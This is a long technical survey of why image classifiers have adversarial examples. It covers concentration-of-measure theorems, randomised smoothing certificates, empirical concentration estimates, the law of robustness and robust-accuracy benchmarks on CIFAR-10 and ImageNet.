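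Suppose there are K equally likely classes. The region outside any one class has probability 1 − 1/K, and enlarging it by a distance t raises its probability to at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K) + t). The added points belong to that class and lie within t of a point with a different label. Summing the added probability over all K classes shows that at least half of all points z lie within 0.67 of a different label if there are two classes, within 0.36 if there are ten, and within 0.20 if there are 1,000. If g stretches distances by at most a factor L, the corresponding pictures differ by at most L times these distances.

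The relevant dimension is k, not the number of pixels. A typical z has norm √k, so the change is relatively small only if k is large and L is not.

They also prove that two classifiers that nearly always agree share adversarial examples, in which the same alteration changes the label each classifier gives. This fits the experimental finding that attacks designed for one network often work on another.

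For CIFAR-10 they trained a generator with k = 100 and estimated its smoothness. The theorem guarantees that, for a quarter of the generated pictures, a change of at most 10% of a typical picture's norm alters the label. They compared this bound with the size of the changes an attack needed on real networks, both when the attack could make any change and when the altered picture also had to come from the generator.

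| | Any change | Change within the generator's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit from the theorem | 10% | 10% |
| Standard network (Wide ResNet) | 0.02% | 0.59% |
| The same design, trained on adversarial examples | 0.20% | 0.83% |

The standard network fails at changes 500 times smaller than those at which the theorem guarantees failure. The theorem holds for this network but explains little of its fragility, and it does not rule out much more robust classifiers.

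The theorem also covers people, since a person who sorts pictures is a classifier. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small changes do not fool people, then natural photographs cannot come from a smooth function of a very high-dimensional Gaussian, contrary to the theorem's assumption.

### Classes spread over a cube

The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues treats images with pixel values between 0 and 1 as points in a solid cube. It uses the corrupted-instance definition, and its main assumption is that the density of each class stays below some limit U. The uniform distribution on the cube has density 1, so U limits how concentrated a class can be compared with images of pure noise.

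Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. The rest of the cube has volume at least 1/2, so by the concentration inequality for the cube, the points farther than ε from it have a total volume of at most ½e^(−πε²). The class can put at most U times that much probability there. So with probability at least

1 − (U/2) · e^(−πε²)

a random picture from the class is either misclassified already or within ε of a picture with a different label.

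If the class is spread evenly over half the cube, U is 2 and 99% of its pictures lie within 1.21 of another label. This is a strong result, because two random points of the cube are about 158 apart at d = 150,528. But a mild restriction on every pixel can make the theorem's guarantee useless. Suppose that every pixel of the class is confined to half of its range. The class then occupies a share 2^(−d) of the cube, and U is 2^d. At d = 3,072 the theorem guarantees a different label only within a distance of 26, while random points of the cube are only about 23 apart.

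Shafahi and colleagues recognise this. They write that the exact properties of real image distributions are impossible to know, and call the question in their title ill-posed because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change. They also consider letting the classifier answer "don't know" for most of the cube. An attacker could then no longer easily produce a wrong label, but could still push pictures into the "don't know" region.

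The theorem is weak when the attacker may change every pixel but only by a small amount, which is the most common rule in experiments. A better proof would not fix this, because some classifiers resist such attacks at most points. For example, a classifier that looks only at whether the first pixel is brighter than 0.5 divides the cube into halves. If no pixel may change by more than 0.03, an attacker can flip the label only for the 6% of points whose first pixel is within 0.03 of the threshold.

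Adding coordinates does not by itself make a problem harder. Replacing every pixel of a handwritten digit with a b by b block of identical pixels multiplies the dimension by b² and all distances between pictures by b. Shafahi and colleagues prove that the best achievable robustness also grows by a factor of exactly b, so it stays the same relative to the size of the pictures. In their formula, the density limit U grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the longer distances.

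### Errors in random noise

All these theorems depend on some assumption about the distribution of the data. Researchers know one distribution near any photograph exactly, because they create it themselves by adding Gaussian noise to the photograph. In 2019 Nic Ford, Justin Gilmer, Nicholas Carlini and Ekin Cubuk applied the isoperimetric inequality to this noise.

Add independent noise of standard deviation σ to each coordinate of a picture, and let the classifier be wrong on a share p of the noisy copies. At least half of the copies then lie within

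−σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of an error. If the boundary near the picture is flat, this is also the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error.

Suppose that σ = 0.1, d = 150,528 and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. The formula then gives a distance of 0.23 to the nearest error, while the noise has length 39, about 167 times as much. A network that classifies 99% of heavily noised copies correctly should therefore still have an error so close to the original image that the difference is invisible. This is how a network can tolerate random noise and still fail under attack.

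The prediction for the clean picture depends on the boundary being flat. If the errors were exactly the 1% of copies with the most noise, the clean picture would be about 39 from the nearest error. Ford and colleagues therefore used an attack to measure the distance for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and found it close to the formula's prediction for a flat boundary. This agrees with the flatness that Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard found in 2016.

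One can therefore check a defence without attacking it. If the defence moves errors farther from the inputs, the network should also make fewer mistakes on noisy inputs. Ford and colleagues found no such improvement for several defences that attackers had already broken.

### Certifying a radius

The same formula can also guarantee safety. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed randomised smoothing, which turns any classifier into a new one. The new classifier makes many noisy copies of the input, runs the old classifier on each, and returns the most frequent label. If that label has probability q among the noisy copies, and q is above 1/2, then no change shorter than

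R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer.

Moving the input by a vector v shifts the noise distribution only along v. Among all sets that have probability q before the move, a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to v loses the most, and its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ‖v‖/σ). This lower bound stays above 1/2 as long as ‖v‖ is below R, so the most frequent label remains the same.

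Strictly, the smoothing result is a companion to the isoperimetric inequality. It limits how much measure a set can lose when shifted, whereas the inequality gives the minimum a set must gain when enlarged. Half-spaces are the extreme case of both, so R is the same expression as Ford and colleagues' distance with p = 1 − q.

Nobody can compute q exactly, so one estimates it by classifying many noisy copies of the picture. Even if all of 100,000 copies get the same label, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that q is above 0.99993, which limits R to about 3.8σ. A larger σ gives a larger radius but hides more of the picture, so the classifier makes more mistakes. On ImageNet, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's best classifier for a radius of 0.5 gave 49% of test pictures a label that was both correct and certified. The certificate guarantees only that the label doesn't change within the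 radius, so a wrong label can be certified too.

A certificate of radius R covers any alteration of Euclidean length below R. An attacker who may change every value by up to t can make an alteration of length t√d, so the certificate covers such attacks only for t below R/√d. For R = 0.5, this limit is 0.009 at d = 3,072, a little over two of the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary image file, and 0.0013 at d = 150,528, a third of one step. Avrim Blum and colleagues showed in 2020 that other kinds of noise do not remove the factor of √d.

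The √d factor matters less if the extra pixels are redundant. When each pixel becomes a b by b block of identical pixels, a network can average over the block, which reduces the noise by a factor of b. The network can then tolerate b times as much noise at the same accuracy. R and √d both grow by a factor of b, so the certified change per pixel stays the same.

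## Whether real images and real networks fit the argument

The 2018 theorems show that if the inputs concentrate, an imperfect classifier has errors close to most of them. Whether photographs concentrate depends only on the photographs, so researchers can investigate it without training a classifier.

### Measuring concentration from samples

If every region containing at least a share p of the images covers most images once it is enlarged by a distance ε, then every classifier with error rate p is fragile. If some such region hardly grows, a classifier could in principle make all its mistakes there and still be robust.

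Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched for such regions in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They had only samples of pictures, which can stand in for the whole distribution only if the regions are simple. If the regions could be arbitrarily complicated, one could draw a tiny ball around each of a few sampled pictures and find no others nearby, merely because the sample is sparse. They therefore considered only regions made up of everything outside T boxes or, for attacks of limited Euclidean length, regions made up of T balls. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value as T grows, provided the sample has at least T⁴ pictures.

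An error region next to a dense cluster soon covers that cluster when it is enlarged, so a good error region lies far from clusters. For the box version, they took the pictures with the closest neighbours, grouped them into T clusters, put a box around each cluster and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. The table compares the best regions they found with the most robust networks of the time. In two of the three rows, the attacker may change every value by up to a fixed amount, which for CIFAR-10 is usually 8/255, or eight brightness steps.

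| Pictures and allowed change | Region's share of pictures | Share after enlarging | Network's error rate | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 per value | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, Euclidean length 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

In the first row, concentration seemed to account for most of the network's weakness. In the other two rows, it left gaps of 18 and 24 percentage points.

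A better search can only widen these gaps, because every region found is evidence that growth can be at least that small. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half-spaces. They first tested both methods on standard Gaussian points in 784 dimensions, where the right answer is known. If each coordinate may change by 1, a region of probability 5% must grow to at least 26.0%. The half-space method gave 26.4% and the box method 89.8%. On CIFAR-10, with a change of 8/255 per value, the half-space method found a region that grew from 5.2% to 6.3%, where the box method had given 18.1%. On MNIST, with a change of 0.3, the estimate fell from 7.2% to 1.8%. They conclude that concentration is not an important reason why existing classifiers are vulnerable on these images.

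Effective dimension explains why the regions grow so little. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25. If they were independent and normal, a region holding 5% of the pictures would grow to at least 62% when enlarged by a Euclidean distance of 0.49. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that grew only from 5.1% to 5.8%. The variances of the 3,072 values add up to about 190, and if a quarter of that lies along overall brightness, the standard deviation in that direction is about 7. A step of 0.49 is then only about 0.07 standard deviations. If brightness were normally distributed, enlarging the region that holds the brightest 5% of pictures by 0.49 would also bring it to about 5.8%.

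But no sensible learning method would produce a classifier that is wrong about exactly the brightest pictures. Zhang and Evans (2021) make this objection in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, using a mixture of two Gaussian classes. The region that grows least is the far tail of one class, where any reasonable classifier is right. Real errors occur near the boundary between the classes.

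They therefore required the error region to contain ambiguous pictures. They measured ambiguity with a data set in which many people labelled each CIFAR-10 test picture. A picture's label uncertainty is 1 minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the largest share who chose any other label. It is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label, and 2 if everyone agrees on a different one. It averages below 0.1 over all test pictures, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the pictures that robust networks got wrong.

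Requiring a minimum average uncertainty of 0.17 lowered the estimated limit on accuracy under attack from 90% to 82% for classifiers with an ordinary error rate of 8%. The best network at the time reached 66%, which is 34 points short of perfect accuracy. Ordinary errors account for 8 of those points, concentration for about 2 and ambiguous labels for about 8, which leaves 16 unexplained. The 82% limit is only as reliable as the uncertainty requirement, because a region can be ambiguous on average even if no learning method would produce it.

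### Classes that fill a tiny volume

People label photographs reliably despite small changes, so some robust classifier exists for them. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what this implies about the data. They call a distribution "concentrated" if almost all its probability lies in a set of exponentially small volume. This differs from concentration of measure, and calling it "localised" avoids confusing the two.

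Suppose the data lie in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and a classifier is right on a share 1 − δ of inputs even after any change of length ε. Then at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its probability in a set of volume at most

C · e^(−εd)

where C is the volume of the region to which the classifier gives that class's label. To prove this, let A be that region. The points of the class that no attack can move out of A lie at least ε inside its boundary. By the Brunn-Minkowski inequality, removing a layer of thickness ε from A leaves at most (1 − ε)^d of its volume, which is at most e^(−εd).

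The localisation condition is easy to meet in high dimensions. A ball of radius 0.99 has 0.99^d times the volume of a ball of radius 1. At d = 150,528 this factor is about 10^(−657), so a class spread evenly over the smaller ball counts as localised. Localisation doesn't guarantee robustness, because two classes can occupy the same tiny set.

Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes are localised and separated. Suppose each class k has a share 1 − δ of its probability in a set S_k, and at most a share γ within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier is wrong on at most a share δ + γ of inputs under attacks of length ε. This classifier gives label k to every point within ε of S_k. An attack on a point of S_k can succeed only if the altered point is also within ε of another class's set, which means the original point is within 2ε of that set.

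Their example uses a sphere of radius 1. Class 1 surrounds a point P, and its density rises so steeply towards P that the distance from P is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere, so in high dimensions nearly all of it lies about 90 degrees from P. A flat boundary at distance 0.1 from P separates the classes, and an attack of length 0.01 succeeds only on the outermost tenth of class 1. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no information here, because the density of class 1 has no upper limit.

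Theorems that compare a class with the whole cube or sphere give no useful bound when the class is localised. The argument from error regions still applies, because it depends on the class's own distribution. For example, a Gaussian class with a tiny variance is extremely localised, but if a classifier errs on 1% of it, at least half of its points lie within 2.33 standard deviations of an error. Such a class is safe only if the classifier makes no errors on it, which is possible when the classes are separated.

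### The same pictures at four resolutions

Most of these measurements used small images, while the theorems concern what happens as the dimension grows. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, varied the dimension while keeping the subject matter fixed, by shrinking large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. One of their three datasets shows 15 kinds of vegetable seed and another shows 30 kinds of food. The third, ResynthDB, contains images made by ten AI image generators, and the task is to name the generator.

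They first measured how localised the classes are. For each class, they rotated the axes to the directions of greatest variance, drew the smallest box around the class's pictures, and computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / d

The typical side of the box is e^(−λ), so a full cube of side 1 has λ = 0. For vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the typical side shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. For food, λ rose from 0.82 to 2.27, and for the AI pictures from 1.28 to 2.70.

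Part of the rise in λ is an artefact. The method needs more images than dimensions, so the study used at least 30,000 altered copies per class, often made from only a few hundred originals. At 96 pixels a side, d is 27,648. When the sample is barely larger than the dimension, the box comes out too small, which would add about 0.4 to λ even for independent Gaussian samples. That is at most a quarter of the rise for seeds and food, although copies of the same original are far from independent. The whole collections were also strongly localised, with λ between 1.86 and 2.46 at 96 pixels. Much of this localisation therefore comes from what all the images in a collection have in common, not from differences between classes.

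These values empty the bound of Shafahi and colleagues. Let m be the mean squared change per value, so that the Euclidean length of the change is √(dm). If a class is spread over a box with a given λ, the bound on the probability of a successful attack becomes

1 − e^(−d(πm − λ)) / (2π√(dm))

This is positive at these dimensions only if m is at least about λ/π. For λ = 0.8, the attacker would have to change a typical value by half its range. In real attacks, m was between about 10^(−6) and 10^(−4).

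They then trained 192 networks, one for each combination of the three data sets, four resolutions, four designs and four kinds of training or defence. They attacked each network with up to 5,000 small steps per picture and recorded the mean squared change at which the attack succeeded on 90% of the correctly labelled pictures. The table shows the most robust network in each setting, which was usually one trained on adversarial examples. The Euclidean distances are calculated from the mean squared changes.

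| Data set | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | Distance, 64 pixels | Distance, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.7 × 10^(−4) | 4.3 × 10^(−5) | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 3.2 × 10^(−4) | 5.7 × 10^(−5) | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI generators | 7.1 × 10^(−5) | 3.3 × 10^(−6) | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The mean squared change fell by a factor of 15 for seeds, 6 for food and 22 for the AI pictures. But the number of pixels rose by a factor of 39, so the total distance grew by factors of 1.6, 2.6 and 1.3. For standard Gaussian data and a fixed error rate, the distance would have stayed the same and the mean squared change would have fallen by a factor of 39. If the extra pixels had only repeated the old ones, the distance could have grown by a factor of 6.25, in step with the norm of the pictures, with no fall in the mean squared change. The results for the networks were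 between these two cases.

Geometry doesn't force this decline. A classifier for pictures of 256 pixels a side could average each block of 4 by 4 pixels and pass the result to a network trained at 64. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so an attacker would need at least as large a change as at 64 pixels. The classifier would be less accurate on unaltered pictures, since accuracy was typically lower at small sizes. The networks trained on large pictures were more accurate but easier to attack, which suggests they relied on fine detail that a small change can alter.

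One of the four designs supports the same conclusion. It uses CLIP, a pretrained image encoder, and resizes every picture to 224 by 224, so the encoder always receives 150,528 numbers. The mean squared change that fooled its undefended version on food pictures still fell by a factor of 6.5 as picture size rose from 64 to 400 pixels, because the attacker controlled more values and could make finer changes.

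Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also studied attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. They proved that if classes have bounded densities and every label covers at least a fixed share V of the cube, aiming adds at most about √(ln(1/V)/π) to the distance an attack must move an image, or 1.04 for V = 1/30. This theorem, like the one it extends, is of little use for localised classes. In the experiments, an aimed attack needed on average 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change of an ordinary one, or 1.5 to 2 times the distance. They leave open whether the growing vulnerability comes from geometry, the data or the networks.

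### Explanations that start from the classifier

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy attributed adversarial examples to sums with many terms. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of d pixel values, with weights of average size a. An attacker who changes every value by t, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the score by t·a·d. With t = 0.01 and d = 150,528, that is about 1,500a. If the pixels were independent with a standard deviation of 0.25 and all weights had size a, the score would have a standard deviation of about 97a, so an invisible change would move it by about 15 standard deviations. At d = 3,072, the same change per pixel would move it by about two standard deviations.

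Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin objected in 2016 that as the number of pixels grows, the ordinary variation of a classifier's score can grow as fast as the change an attacker can cause. If each pixel becomes a block of identical pixels with identical weights, both grow by the same factor. The attacker's small changes add up to a dangerous total only if the weights vary across pixels in ways that images do not.

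The weights of an untrained network are random, so they do vary in this way. Daniely (2025) proves in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* that such networks have adversarial examples near any given picture, whatever the distribution of pictures. The simplest case is a network f with f(−x) = −f(x). Over all rotated copies of a picture x, f is equally often positive and negative. Rotations concentrate as points on a sphere do, so nearly every rotated copy lies close to one where f has the opposite sign. Random weights have no preferred direction, so x behaves like a randomly rotated copy.

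If the first layer connects every unit to every pixel, the proof shows that at d = 150,528, with probability 99%, the network's output changes sign within a distance of 3.4% of the picture's norm. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter at every position, the relevant dimension is the number of values per position. A colour picture has only three, so the guaranteed distance is longer than the picture's norm. For fully connected networks, Daniely and Shacham had earlier required each layer to be narrower than the one before. Bartlett and colleagues required only that no layer be exponentially wider than another, and Montanari and Wu then removed all conditions on width. Training destroys the symmetry these proofs rely on, so they explain why a network is fragile before training but not why it remains fragile afterwards.

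In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks remain easy to fool because the features that small alterations can change are useful for classification. They altered CIFAR-10 training pictures slightly so that a standard network classified each as a randomly chosen class, then labelled each picture with that class. To a person, nearly all the labels were wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63% of ordinary test pictures correctly, where guessing gives 10%. In a harder version, the new label was always the next class in the list, so what people see in a picture was consistently paired with the wrong class. The network still got 44% right. The alterations must have contained patterns that also go with those classes in ordinary photographs.

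The example of a slightly shifted mean shows how a feature can be both predictive and fragile. With a shift of 0.05 standard deviations in each of 150,528 independent coordinates, the ideal classifier makes about one error in 10²². Yet an attacker can bring a typical point to the boundary by changing each coordinate by 0.025 standard deviations, which cancels the real evidence the classifier uses. The total change has length 9.7, or 2.5% of the point's norm.

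A network this fragile can still pass ordinary tests. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared attacks with random changes. For each picture on which an attack could fool the network, they drew 2,000 random changes, each up to a multiple of the attack's length, and checked whether any changed the network's label. In the first three rows, each network told two classes apart, and the values are medians over pairs of classes.

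| Test pictures | Fooled by an attack | Of these, fooled by random changes up to 5 times as long | Up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Clothing | 53% | 13% | 57% |
| Traffic signs | 77% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50) | 94% | not tested | 2.5% |

If the boundary were flat and the attack had found the shortest way across, there would be only about a 1 in 30,000 chance that any of 2,000 random changes, each ten times as long as the attack's, would fool a CIFAR-10 network. The actual figure was 41%, so the boundaries curve or the simple attack overshot, and probably both. The contrast is still stark on ImageNet, where d is 49 times larger. Sutton and colleagues also found that training with random noise greatly reduced accuracy but barely reduced the success of attacks.

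One criticism of methods that certify robustness by adding noise is that finding a single failure at random can take exponentially many samples. This is a good argument against testing a fixed network with noise, but a weaker one against randomised smoothing, which only has to estimate how often the most frequent label occurs.

### The law of robustness

Another possible cause of fragility is that the networks are too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training examples with d coordinates, scaled so that typical norms are about 1. The labels are numbers between −1 and 1 with some unpredictable noise of variance σ². A model with p parameters "fits below the noise level" if its mean squared training error is at most σ² − a for some a > 0, so that it has partly memorised the noise. With high probability, every such model f satisfies,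 up to constants and logarithmic factors,

Lip(f) ≥ (a/σ) · √(nd/p)

where Lip(f) is the largest factor by which f can stretch distances. About n parameters are enough to fit n examples, but the function may then be as steep as √d. A smooth fit, with Lip(f) of order 1, takes about nd parameters.

The proof begins with a single function f of steepness L and random labels of +1 and −1. The points where f is +1 are at least 2/L from those where it is −1. By isoperimetry, two sets that far apart cannot both be large, so one of them has probability at most about e^(−d/L²). To fit the data, f needs a good share of the n points in each set, which happens with probability of order e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters offers roughly e^p distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging gives the law, that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

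The law is nearly the best possible, because storing every training example and putting a smooth bump of the right height at each gives a smooth fit with n(d + 1) parameters. The law still applies to a small network made by compressing a large trained one, but it doesn't apply if training stops before the model starts to fit the noise.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments on MNIST, in a discussion they call highly speculative. MNIST networks became robust at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. With 60,000 pictures and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, nd is between 1 million and 10 million. For ImageNet they guess that the effective dimension is about a hundred times smaller than the number of values in a picture. This gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the robust networks of 2021 had, but the conclusion depends heavily on that guess. They also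 cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's dimension. With 14 million pictures, that gives only 560 million parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached.

The law requires every 1-Lipschitz function of the data to have a spread of order 1/√d, or about 2% of the typical norm at d = 3,072. CIFAR-10 as a whole fails this condition badly, because by the estimate above the spread of overall brightness alone is about half the typical distance from the mean. The theorem also covers mixtures of distributions that each concentrate, so it may apply within narrow groups of similar pictures, though their effective dimension is unknown. If the data satisfy only a Poincaré inequality, a weaker law holds, with n√d/p in place of √(nd/p). The Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits theorem, which several groups proved in October 2026, extends the weaker law to all isotropic log-concave data.

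The law of robustness is much weaker without isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for general distributions, a smooth fit may need only on the order of n parameters, instead of nd. The lower bound on steepness for all bounded distributions is of order n^(1/d). For 60,000 pictures in 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.004, and with an intrinsic dimension of 20 it is still only 1.7.

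More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the law to accuracy under attack on new data. If f fits below the noise level and an attacker can move inputs by r, the squared error under attack is larger on new data than on the training data by at least

σ² − (√(σ² − a) + r·Lip(f))²

A smooth function that memorises noisy training data keeps a low error on that data even under attack, but its error on new data can never be below σ². Its low training error therefore gives a false impression of robustness. This argument leads to a lower bound on steepness for arbitrary data, again of order n^(1/d).

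### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

Researchers usually measure robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly under a standard set of attacks. The attacks may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The 2018 network in the first table scored 47%. The best network reached 66% by 2021, and in 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained one that scored 74%. Later that year Sajjad Amini and colleagues modified the trained network and raised its score to 75%.

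Bartoldson and colleagues also measured how robust accuracy grows with network size and the amount of training data. They predicted that it would level off near 90%, and that scaling alone would be an impractical way to get there. In a small test, they showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy under attack is also about 90%. Some attacks had altered the picture so much that it no longer matched its label.

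The estimate for people is higher than the 82% limit of Zhang and Evans, which applies only to classifiers that get 8% of unaltered pictures wrong. People get about 5% of them wrong, and the best ordinary networks about 1% or less. Under attack, however, people are more accurate than the best networks by about 15 percentage points.
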